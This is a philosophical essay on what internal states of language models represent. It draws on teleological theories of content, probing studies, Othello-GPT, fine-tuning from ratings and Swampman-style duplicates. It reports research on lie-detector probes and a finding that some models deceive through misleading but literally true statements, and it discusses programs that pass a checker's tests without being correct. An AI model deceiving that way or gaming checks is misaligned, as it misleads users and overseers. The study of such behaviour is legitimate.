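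A model's training history can help decide whether a state represents approval by raters. LLaMA 30b was trained only to predict text, so nothing in it could have been selected for pleasing raters. Approval is a serious candidate for a model that was also fine-tuned on people's ratings, but a probe trained on uncontroversial facts would look the same in both models.

Levinstein and Herrmann also apply Harding's condition of use. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts carry good information and derive entirely from the uncle, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe may likewise extract something from a model that the model itself never uses. Researchers can check by pushing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.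 According to Joshi and colleagues, accurate probes sometimes find directions that don't reliably change behaviour. Even when behaviour does change, the test doesn't show which candidate content the state has. If a model calls widely believed statements "true", altering its state for "widely believed" would also change its answers.

The most recent work has added more candidate contents than it has ruled out. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probes rest on three flawed assumptions, and propose one that sorts statements into more than two classes. This seems sensible, since a two-class probe has to classify a statement as true or false even if the model has no information about it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with failures in role-play and with spurious correlations, and cites a February 2026 paper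 reporting that directions in language models can change dramatically over a conversation. If that applies to truth, a probe fitted to isolated statements may be reading the wrong direction by the end of a long conversation. Alternatively, the direction may represent what is true in the conversation so far, for example in a story the model is helping to write.

A simple alternative to probing is to ask a model whether its own statements are truthful. In tests that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, models asked to do this scored 0.82 on average, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers' best technique, which scored 0.88, was to put the same question to a model they had fine-tuned for honesty. It beat more complicated strategies, including truth probing.

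Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would miss some attempts to mislead. Berger (2026, *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*) tested three open-source models and found that some of them reliably deceive by making misleading statements that are not false. A state that represents such a statement as true would be accurate, so the deception would have to show up elsewhere in the network.

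## What are a language model's states selected to represent?

Probing a language model's activations does not settle whether a state represents what is true, what people believe or what they are likely to write. According to teleological theories, the answer depends on what the state did in training that explains why the network still has it. This assumes that training can give states functions.

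Developers usually train a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the same network on narrower aims, such as giving answers that people prefer. Each stage uses a different training signal to adjust the weights, so a state could acquire one function in pre-training and another in fine-tuning.

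The main question is whether either kind of training can make a state represent something outside language. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams discusses a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns which telegraph signals usually follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one islander in place of the other. The octopus can send suitable replies to messages about coconuts, but it seems to have no way of connecting the messages with coconuts.

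### Facts about words

Fintan Mallory begins with a program much simpler than a modern chatbot. Tomáš Mikolov's Word2Vec (2013) gives every word an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places the word at a point in a space with many dimensions. In one version, the program takes a word *w* from a text and predicts the words near it. Each possible neighbour *c* has a second list of numbers, and the program calculates

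P(c | w) = e^(v_w · u_c) / (the sum of e^(v_w · u_k) over every word k)

where v_w is the embedding of *w*, u_c is the second list for *c*, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding up the results. Training adjusts both lists so that the words that really occur near *w* become more probable. Suppose "grass" makes up half the neighbours of both "cow" and "goat", and "milk" makes up the other half. The best predictions for the two words are then identical, so training pushes their embeddings together, although nobody has told the program that cows and goats are animals.

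Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to these embeddings and argues that their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. He also calls them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, Millikan's term for those that both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. For instance, a monkey's eagle call both reports an eagle and makes other monkeys look up. On this view, the embedding of "cow" would both describe where the word occurs and direct the program's predictions.

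Papineau's account of content seems to give the same result. The part of the program that uses an embedding has the function of predicting the word's neighbours correctly. If it predicts "grass" near "cow", it succeeds when the two words occur near each other in texts, and what cows eat matters only because it affects what people write. Training can also give "unicorn" a good embedding, although there are no unicorns to track.

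Mallory adds that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for *iconic* representation, because changing one embedding into another corresponds to a change in content. In an early result with a different kind of network, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gave roughly the embedding of "queen". If the contents are facts about contexts, the change in content here could be from contexts that contain "he" to contexts that contain "she".

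Word2Vec gives a word the same embedding wherever it occurs. A large language model computes new activations for each token from the text around it, and these could carry information about much more than a word's usual neighbours. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion about large models. It argues that they have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history, and that the activations of pre-trained models represent *co-occurrence statistics*, or how often words occur together.

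Iwan Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland but right about how people complete the sentence. Williams thinks that pre-training supports counting this answer as a success, because the training procedure does not detect whether the likeliest continuation of a text is false, and so would not discourage the model from producing it.

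But people wrote "Warsaw" in the training texts because Warsaw was the capital of Poland at the time. Millikan could appeal to the cow because it explained why the labellers wrote 1, and she could appeal to Poland here in the same way. The training texts are messier than a set of labels, though, because they also include novels, lies and popular mistakes. The model gets credit for predicting those too, and the facts don't explain that credit.

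### From text back to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they have since revised, that some states of language models are about the world. They require such a state to carry information about something in the world and to have the function of carrying that information.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the first requirement is easy to meet. People wrote the training texts while dealing with the world, so the texts carry information about it, which the model gets indirectly. Most human thoughts about enriched uranium have an equally indirect source, because few people have been near any. Goldstein and Levinstein also try to answer the objection that a system whose only input is text cannot be connected to the world.

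Williams notes that such indirect links face a difficulty because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is therefore poor evidence of a coconut nearby. This is a stronger objection to treating each use of the word as a signal than to claiming that texts carry general information. The fact that coconuts grow on palms affects which words occur near "coconut", even if no writer had a coconut in view.

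The second requirement is harder. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate function*, which is to predict the next token, from *ultimate functions* that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They argue that training can select a state for its contribution to an ultimate function. Papineau's teleological theory instead looks to the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have. For a language model's output, that effect is matching the next token, so his approach seems to favour contents about text.

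Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about pre-training is based on efficiency. There are usually far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations, so a network can save resources by tracking the situation instead of memorising texts. In a simple invented game, three lamps, A, B and C, start switched off. Someone presses the lamps' switches ten times, writing down the lamp's letter each time, and an observer then writes which lamps are on. There are 3^10, or 59,049, possible strings of letters, but only four possible results, because an even number of lamps must be on after ten presses. With twenty presses, there are about 3.5 billion strings and still only four results. A network could predict the observer's sentence by storing every string, but it could do the same with three on-off states, one for each lamp, that flip whenever the lamp's letter occurs.

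The argument gives a good reason to expect such states, but it doesn't settle whether the state for lamp A represents that the lamp is on or that the letter A has occurred an odd number of times. The two can differ only if the record contains a mistake. In each case below, the letter A occurs an odd number of times, so the network predicts "A is on".

| What happened | Lamp A | The observer writes | Prediction |
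|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone recorded the game correctly | On | "A is on" | Right |
| The person at the switches wrote A once instead of B | Off | "A is off" | Wrong |
| The observer misread the lamp | On | "A is off" | Wrong |

In the middle case, the prediction fails even though the letters agree with the network's state, which supports the lamp as the state's content. But the prediction also fails in the last case, where the state agrees with the lamp, and this counts against the lamp. The prediction is right whenever the observer writes "A is on", so a content about the coming text fits the record better than one about the lamp or the letters. It plays the same role as "picture that a labeller would mark 1" did in the cow case. To prefer the lamp, one has to add that the lamp usually explains what the observer writes.

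Errors in ordinary texts may even support the view that some of a model's states represent the world. A model that has to predict both encyclopedias and conversations between people who believe popular myths could use one state for the facts and another for the kind of writer. The second state would explain how the model predicts falsehoods successfully, and the first could still have the function of tracking the facts. The efficiency argument allows for such a division, but only experiments on a particular model can show whether it has one.

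### A model that learned Othello

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They found that its activations carried information about the board position.

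A list of moves doesn't include the colours of the discs, which can change many times during a game. A record of the position is therefore useful for predicting legal moves well across many different games, just as the three on-off states are useful to the network in the lamp game.

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. Nanda and colleagues found that directions in the model's activations encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. To test whether the model uses this information, they changed the activations to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board.

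The opening position shows what such a change should do. White has discs on d4 and e5, Black has discs on e4 and d5, and Black can legally move to c4, d3, e6 or f5. If d4 became black, moves to c4 and d3 would no longer trap anything, but a move to f6 would trap the white disc on e5. A model that uses its record of the board should then favour f6 instead of c4 and d3. No legal game could produce this position before the first move, so the model could not get the answer by recalling a game.

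These experiments support the claim that the model uses information about separate squares. They don't rule out that its states represent the text, because in a correctly recorded game, the moves and the rules determine the colour of every disc. "The disc on d4 is black" is then true in exactly the same cases as "the moves so far are of a kind that leaves d4 black". If a computer generated the games, there may never have been a physical board. The position would be an abstract fact about the moves, so a state that represents it would be a less clear case of representing something outside a text than a state about cows or Poland.

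Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional worries about the determinacy of content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That seems right for many purposes. Someone predicting what happens when they flip a square will do better to think about boards than about enormous sets of move lists. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's opponents also offer an explanation, based on patterns in text, so choosing between text and world is still a question about determinacy. Even if one description of the model is more useful, that doesn't establish that training favoured one content over the other.

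They don't claim that Othello settles the question for ordinary language. Games have fixed pieces and strict rules, whereas most texts are open-ended. In a 2026 post about the paper, they still present the argument from pre-training as the more tentative one and consider it most plausible in formally constrained domains.

They also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from a prompt. For instance, a prompt might list colour words with numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, such as [0, 100, 100] for cyan, and then ask for the numbers for another colour. The right answer depends on the colour. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks trained to predict sequences can learn to perform something like gradient descent as they process an input, without changing their weights. If language models do this with a list of colours, each example could teach the model something.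 But the examples are text, so one can again ask whether the model learns about the colours or about the numbers that people write next to their names.

### What people prefer

Coelho Mollo and Millière place more weight on fine-tuning. Their main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which usually works as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
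2. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers.
3. They train the language model to give answers with high scores, while keeping its behaviour fairly close to what it was before.

A newer method, *direct preference optimisation*, leaves out the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable.

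A language model can be fine-tuned on the choices of judges who pick whichever answer contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training favours internal states that carry information about the world, because that information helps the model give true answers. Success then depends on facts about the world as well as on how people write. The model need not be very accurate, since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness, two other common aims of fine-tuning, also depend on facts outside the text.

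*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view. It describes fine-tuning as the prediction of tokens from more specialised data, sometimes with human feedback to decide which completion is correct. It concludes that any implicit beliefs a model had would concern statistical relations between tokens. Token prediction is a fair description of the model's output in both pre-training and fine-tuning. But two answers can be equally likely as text when only one is true, and a judge's choice between them adds something that pre-training did not supply.

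*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* agrees that fine-tuning changes what the states represent, but holds that it redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their judgements of a model's outputs. A small reward model can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose it gives an answer the score

score = (w_t × t) + (w_b × b)

where *t* is 1 if the answer is true, *b* is 1 if the raters believe it, and both are otherwise 0. The predicted probability that the raters prefer the first of two answers is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second)). There are 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer, and the raters always believe exactly one of the two. Both weights start at zero and the step size is 1. With the usual loss function, the first step of training gives the following results.

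| The raters | Change to the weight for "true" | Change to the weight for "believed" |
|---|---|---|
| Know every answer and always choose it | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Believe the false answer in 100 pairs and choose it | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Know every answer but choose the wrong one by accident in 100 pairs | +0.4 | +0.4 |

If the raters make no errors, the record fits "true" and "believed by the raters" equally well, just as the confounded set fit "cow" and "grass" equally well. Accidental errors weaken both fits equally. Only the raters' false beliefs separate the two candidates, and they favour "believed". The successes could then still be described as "true, or one of these hundred misconceptions", but "believed by the raters" covers the same answers without a list and explains why the raters chose them.

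Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that in the other 900 pairs, the raters usually hold their beliefs because those beliefs are true. If they believe that a bridge has three arches after looking at it, the bridge explains both the belief and the reward. This reply is better than pointing out that the raters were instructed to choose the truth, because those instructions express the designers' aim and the training signal contains only the raters' choices. It is strongest for subjects on which the raters are reliable, and weak where many people share a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to domains where fine-tuning has emphasised accuracy.

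Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure". He finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model's states are about anything, when it isn't the reason language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and content are separate, since many simple organisms have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive results without such states.

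That seems right, but a related objection is harder to answer. A selected effect has to help explain why the state exists. If pre-training produced a state that fine-tuning barely altered, fine-tuning does not explain why the state exists, though it may explain why the state now influences the model's answers. Dretske's account of recruitment covers this situation, in which the indicator exists before learning connects it to behaviour, so fine-tuning may fit his account better than pre-training does.

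### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves real selection but asks what it selects for. A frog's detector helped ancestral frogs eat, so their survival depended on the same world that the detector represents. Training selects a language model for producing suitable text. Human raters have direct contact with the world, but they pass the model only a number, which adjusts the probability of similar text. Cojocariu concludes that the model derives its connection to the world from the raters.

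He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector responds because a fly is there, and it stops when the fly leaves. Fires are among the remote causes of a language model's weights, since people who had seen fires wrote about them. But a fire starting or going out has no effect on the model.

In Cojocariu's example, settlers take a language model from Earth to Mars. The meanings of their words soon change with their surroundings. "Outside" now means a deadly vacuum, and "heavy" changes because gravity is only 0.38 of Earth's. The model keeps generating suggestions to step outside for fresh air until developers train it on new texts by the settlers. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

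Theories of function allow for cases like the Mars example, so it doesn't show that the model's states lack content. A frog moved to a laboratory full of pellets still snaps at them, and a cow detector in a dark stable classifies horses as cows. If the model's state has the function of tracking where people can breathe, its advice on Mars is an error, and the state can be in error only if it has content. The example does show that any content the state has depends on the past, and that nothing in the model's present surroundings updates it.

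The claim about borrowing is more serious, but an animal's reproductive success can depend on human approval without the animal's states being about approval. People bred dogs that point at game birds by choosing which dogs had puppies, and a pointing dog's state seems to be about the bird. Cojocariu could answer that the dog sees and smells birds and has needs of its own, so its breeders only redirected a connection that already existed. This suggests that relying on another creature's judgement doesn't by itself prevent a state from being about the world. The language model differs from the dog in combining borrowed judgement with purely textual input.

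Cojocariu himself holds that organisms connect to the world through experience, before they have language. He argues that no evaluation carried out in language could distinguish this connection from sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If he is right, no selection history could provide the connection, even if the training signal came directly from the world.

### Rewards from checkers and actions

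Some rewards don't depend on what a rater believes. Developers can use an automatic checker, such as a program that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with the model's answer, or one that runs the model's code on a set of tests. People write the checker, but nobody has to hold a belief about the particular answer, just as nobody has to hold one when a pressure plate writes a label whenever a cow stands on it. The claim that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs is therefore less convincing when the reward comes from an automatic checker.

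The checker rewards any answer that passes its tests. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker runs ten tests on each. Of these programs, 700 are correct and pass every test, 50 pass every test but fail on other lists, and 250 fail at least one test. The checker therefore rewards 750 programs, of which only 700 are correct. If a state in the model responds to tricks that satisfy the tests, training has favoured that response. On a teleological theory, this is a reason to say that the state represents passing rather than correctness.

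More thorough tests would reduce the 50 cases. If no such cases remained, every rewarded program would be both correct and able to pass, and we could no longer use the record to distinguish the two contents. Correctness would then be a stronger explanation of the reward, because the programs would pass by sorting lists properly. With multiplication, the checker can check every answer the model gives, so the remaining alternative, "the answer this checker accepts", would matter only if the checker later developed a fault.

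Training a model through action connects its states to the world more directly, but giving it a body isn't enough without that training. SayCan, for example, uses a language model to divide a request about a spilled drink into steps such as finding a sponge, which a robot then carries out. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so its states gain no new functions from the robot's movements. They also doubt that learning to match pictures with their captions, as CLIP does, gives a model's states any function beyond the matching.

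They consider models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA better candidates, because further training teaches these models to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve physical goals. Their 2026 post also mentions Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. They argue that training keeps at least some states in such systems because they contribute to actions with the right physical results. This also helps with the distality problem. A robot can't lift a pattern of pixels, so if training rewards it for lifting cups, the cup itself explains the reward, just as the fly, not its retinal image, explains why the frog was fed.

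However, a state's function depends largely on how the developers measure success. If they train a robot only to copy recorded movements, its loss is low when its movement matches the recording, whether or not that movement would have lifted the cup. If a sensor in the gripper gives the reward, a state could acquire the function of setting off the sensor. For each kind of signal, every success meets some immediate condition, which can differ from the facts that developers care about.

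| Source of the signal | What every success has in common | When it comes apart from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The next token in a text | The text continues that way | The text is fiction, a lie or a common mistake |
| Raters' choices | The raters prefer the answer | The raters share a false belief |
| An automatic checker | The answer passes | The tests miss an error |
| Recorded movements | The movement matches the recording | The recorded movement would now miss the cup |
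| A sensor in the gripper | The sensor responds | Something other than a cup sets it off |

Some systems combine a language model with search, memory and other tools. If such a system looks up a train time, stores it and books a ticket, the content might belong to the language model, the stored record or the whole system over time. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts may acquire contents through different histories. For instance, the developers might have trained the language model on raters' choices and the search program on whether users clicked on its results.

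### Words, chains and structures

Other writers explain the meaning of a model's outputs without appealing to the functions of its internal states. Grindrod applies theories of what gives words their meaning. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use the chains of communication that pass a name from one user to the next. On either approach, a model's output "Paris" could mean Paris because the model produces a word from an existing language. That may be enough to make the output true or false, but we can't infer from it what an activation inside the model represents, just as we can't infer from the meaning of "cow" whether a hidden unit responds to cows or grass.

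In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats the whole model as philosophers of science treat a scientific model. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed, and not the world directly. This view too is compatible with almost any answer about what individual states represent. A model of good encyclopedia entries might contain states about rivers, or only states about sentences that mention rivers.

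Iwan Williams considers *structural correspondence*, in which relations among a system's internal states match relations among things in the world. A street map corresponds to a town in this way. Language models have some structural correspondences too. Abdou and colleagues, for example, found a modest match between the way models arrange colour words and the way people perceive colours. But such correspondences are very common. The distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore counts a correspondence as representation only if the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how well they match the relations in the world.

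A study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick bears on the first requirement. They found that models answering questions about capital cities add a particular set of numbers to the activations for a country. When the researchers added the same numbers in other cases, "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often raised a city's rank among the possible answers without putting it first. Williams suggests, more speculatively, that a model might work out the change from France to Paris and apply it to Poland:

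activation for "Warsaw" ≈ activation for "Poland" + (activation for "Paris" − activation for "France")

If so, the model's answers would depend on relations between its states. He uses the second requirement, which concerns training, to decide whether those relations represent countries and capitals or the words for them. In his view, pre-training rewards likely text, while human feedback rewards answers partly for what they mean. Structural correspondence therefore raises the same dispute about what counts as success. A match between a model's colour states and perceived colours could also be a side effect of the model's reliance on patterns in the use of colour words, if those patterns happen to match the colours.

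### Contents without a human concept

So far the candidates have been things people already have words for, such as truth, belief, capitals and likely text. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents might be partly or wholly "alien". People and language models learn under different pressures and succeed at different tasks, so a model might track features that matter for prediction, reward or control without dividing up the world as people do, even though people wrote its training data.

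Suppose one state in a model responds to proverbs, legal boilerplate and aeroplane safety notices. People repeat all three in nearly fixed wording, which makes the next token unusually easy to predict, so training could favour a single state for text of that kind, even though it looks like a disjunction to a person. "Fixed wording" is still a rough human description. A model might have a state for a more exact property that affects prediction and that nobody has had a reason to name.

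A seemingly disjunctive collection of triggers may be evidence of error, of a badly chosen vehicle, or of a single property that people haven't noticed. Ilyas and colleagues similarly found that picture classifiers use faint patterns that people can't see. Suppose a state responds to proverbs, boilerplate and one line of a poem. The response to the poem is an error if the state's content is "proverb or boilerplate", but it may be accurate if the content is "text that people repeat word for word" and the line is famous enough to be quoted that way.

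A defender could count any response as correct by proposing an alien content that includes it, which would bring back the disjunction problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles and help predict the results of interventions. These requirements rule out an alien content chosen after the fact to fit the state's responses. "Fixed wording" does better, because it predicts that the state will respond to the words of a marriage service but not to a reworded proverb, and it explains why training would have favoured such a state.

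## Do identical networks with different histories represent the same things?

Daniel Dennett describes a US-built drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q. Certain metal slugs put it into the same state just as reliably, and people call those cases mistakes. Dennett argues that the device is a quarter detector, and not a "quarter or slug" detector, only because of the purposes of its makers, owners and users.

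Suppose the machine then goes to Panama and its mechanism never changes. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If the owner of a local soft-drink franchise chose the machine because it accepts balboas, Dennett says, its response to the first balboa is already correct, and a US quarter now counts as a slug. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first response means nothing, and it becomes a balboa detector only when somebody notices that it is useful and starts using it.

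An indication-based theory can explain part of this change, since in Panama the machine's state occurs mostly with balboas. But it can't distinguish the machine that someone chose from the one that arrived by accident, because both receive the same coins.

Fodor dismissed such examples as irrelevant, arguing that a machine's states have only the meaning people give them. Dennett thinks that people are fancier machines of the same kind, and that there is no deeper fact about what their states mean either. Artificial networks allow a more exact comparison than coins do, because engineers can make two networks with identical weights.

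### A duplicate without a past

In Donald Davidson's 1987 version, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and that he meant nothing by the sounds he made. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. In *On Swampkinds*, she explains that Davidson was worried about the replica's missing personal past, while she was more concerned about its missing ancestors.

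Teleological theories seem to imply that Swampman has no thoughts. Most people find that hard to believe, so critics use him as a counterexample.

Millikan replies that Swampman does not belong to the kinds that psychology studies. A *real kind*, in her sense, is a group whose members resemble each other for a reason, so that studying a few teaches us about the rest. Humans resemble each other because their genes are copies of earlier genes and because selection removes many harmful changes. Swampman resembles Davidson because they have the same inner structure. Neither reason connects Swampman with other people. For example, it follows logically that he has a salivation reflex, since he is a replica of a man who has one, but the causes that gave humans the reflex had no part in giving it to him. Millikan adds that none of his organs can work properly or improperly, and that thinking is no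 more the function of his brain than any other use it could be put to.

Neander also held that the common intuition is mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she traced it to a habit that misleads people only in invented cases. The habit is reliable in ordinary life because anything in nature that looks so intricately organised for a purpose has in fact come from selection or design.

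Papineau's reply, by contrast, doesn't require the intuition to be false. *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H2O. The theory concerns what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory can't claim to reduce content to selection while admitting that something could have content without it. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, offers a version of the objection that uses only real organisms. Networks make Papineau's reply harder to rely on, because networks whose weights have an unusual history can actually be made.

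Conscious experience makes it harder to give up the intuition that Swampman's states have content. If he has an experience of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on a person's internal state at the time, so he could hold that Swampman has no experiences either. Neander and Papineau instead allowed that a creature might be conscious without having any states with content.

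Shea's position is easier to accept. Swampman's states have no content when he is created, but he starts to learn from the results of his actions, which also help to keep him alive. Once this feedback begins to stabilise his behaviour, his states can represent things. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, calls this a welcome result. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, defends a similar middle position, on which a structure has content only if the reason it is still present gives it a function. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that Swampman's own brain would give his thoughts content by improving how well they fit his surroundings as he looks around.

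### What does the past explain?

The objection has a stronger form that doesn't require Swampman to have thoughts. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, concedes that Millikan and her allies defeated Swampman as a counterexample, and proposes using him to test explanations instead. Richmond compares this to teaching a student who thinks that explanations in quantum mechanics depend on conscious observers. The teacher can ask the student to imagine a physics laboratory in a universe without consciousness. The explanations would work just as well there, so consciousness contributes nothing to them. The universe can be fantastical because it isn't offered as an example of anything.

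When damage to part of the brain leaves an ability intact, psychologists conclude that the ability did not depend on that part. Similarly, if we remove Swampman's history but leave his brain alone, every explanation of how he catches a ball or finds his way home still works, so his history seems to add nothing to what his states can do.

This is even clearer for networks, because two files with the same weights give the same output for every input, and every probe or intervention gives the same result on both. Millikan herself accepts that Davidson and Swampman belong to one real kind, defined by their inner structure. By the same reasoning, a researcher who works out how a circuit operates in a trained network has also worked out how it operates in a chance duplicate.

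A historical theorist can agree with all of this and reply that it concerns only *how* a system behaves. Shea imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created in a swamp. One reaches for grapes and gets them, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither monkey is making a mistake in any substantial sense. After the first has eaten a few grapes, its success helps explain *why* it still reaches as it does. If something then disturbs its aim, there is a standard by which it fails.

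A critic could object that this argument assumes its conclusion by defining "failure" in terms of history. We can explain why the second monkey goes hungry even before it has a history. Some philosophers therefore base functions on present contributions to survival and other biological goals. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, reply that on such accounts, a malfunction no longer counts as one when it becomes widespread enough. If a disease stopped nearly everyone's lungs from working, lungs would no longer regularly contribute to survival, so they would have no function and could not be malfunctioning.

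That reply applies well to software, because one fault can affect every copy of a program at once. If an update made every copy of a cow detector receive its pictures upside down, and they all stopped recognising cows, we would want to say that they were all failing. That judgement is hard to justify on a theory based only on their present contributions. But the designers' purpose also provides a standard for failure, so the example shows that present contributions are not enough without showing that selection is necessary.

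Egan also objects that even if a frog's past gives one of its states standards of success, it is equally true that flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects cause that state. Shea prefers the content "nutritious flying object" because it most directly explains how the frog gets fed. Egan thinks this preference reflects what theorists find transparent, and that content is only a convenient description of the underlying facts. If she is right, two histories could give a state different standards of success without either history fixing exactly what the state represents.

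### One unit, seven histories

The two-input unit, with equally strong signals for cows and grass, can stand in for a whole network. Suppose labellers got a random 12% of each kind of picture in the mixed set wrong. Training then produces a cow weight of 4, a grass weight of 0 and a constant *b* of −2, all rounded to the nearest whole number. The output is 0.88 when there is a cow and 0.12 when there isn't.

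The same three numbers could come about in at least seven ways:

1. Training from scratch, as just described.
2. Copying the file.
3. Training a new unit, the *student*, to match the first unit's outputs on the mixed set. Engineers call this *distillation* and the first unit the *teacher*.
4. Averaging the weights of two trained units, one with weights of 5 and 1 and the other with 3 and −1, where *b* is −2 in both.
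5. An engineer typing in the numbers.
6. A random-number generator producing them by chance, with nobody testing the result.
7. Retraining a grass detector, with weights of 0 and 4, on the first unit's pictures and labels.

None of the training pictures showed a horse. Now a horse in bad light sets the cow input *c* to 1, and all seven units output 0.88. Whether this is an error depends on the theory. In the table, "strict selection" means a theory on which functions come only from selection among rivals. "Stated" marks a verdict found in the literature for the same sort of history, even if the example is a person or a vending machine. The other verdicts are inferences from the theories.

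| History | Pure indication (all inferred) | Asymmetric dependence (all inferred) | Strict selection | Shea's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | No error | Error, if the response to horses depends on the response to cows | Error, if training is selection (inferred) | Error (inferred) |
| Copied file | No error | Same | Same as the original (inferred) | Same as the original (inferred) |
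| Student | No error | Same | Error, if training is selection and cows explain the teacher's outputs (inferred) | Error, if cows explain the teacher's outputs (inferred) |
| Averaged weights | No error | Same | Unclear until someone selects the average (inferred) | Error by the engineers' purpose (inferred) |
| Set by hand | No error | Same | No content of its own (inferred) | Error by the designer's purpose (stated) |
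| Chance | No error | Same | No content (stated, for Swampman) | No content until feedback shapes it (stated, for Swampman) |
| Retrained | No error | Same | Error, if the new use has selected the response (stated, for Dennett's machine) | Error, from recent feedback (inferred) |

The verdicts in the first two columns don't vary with history. Under pure indication, the unit's content includes the horse in every case, and under asymmetric dependence, only how the unit's responses now depend on each other matters. For the first row, Landau and Keren say that on Shea's view a system can acquire content through learning, and that a language model's lack of biological evolution need not be a decisive obstacle, but they don't discuss a case like the horse.

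In Shea's theory, a system can have a task through either stabilisation or design, so designers' purposes count. He does not use design to explain where content originally comes from, because a designer's purpose already has content.

### Copies and averages

A copied network differs from Swampman, who resembles Davidson only by coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson. When someone copies a trained network's file, the copy has a cow weight of 4 because the original does, and the original has it because of its training. If training had produced different weights, the copy would have those instead. So whatever explains the original's weights also helps explain the copy's.

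If the original unit has a function, there seems to be no good reason to deny it to the copy. Copying isn't selection, since a computer copies a bad file as readily as a good one, but no individual heart was selected over a rival either. A heart has its function because of the hearts it descends from. Millikan counts a particular model of car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, as a rough real kind, and copies of a file resemble each other much more closely than cars do.

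Suppose a storage fault changes the cow weight in a copy of the network from 4 to −4. The output is now 0.002 when there is a cow and 0.12 when there isn't, so a higher output indicates that there is no cow. On a pure indication theory, the unit must now represent the absence of cows, and do so accurately. If functions pass to copies, it is instead a broken cow detector, much as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin.

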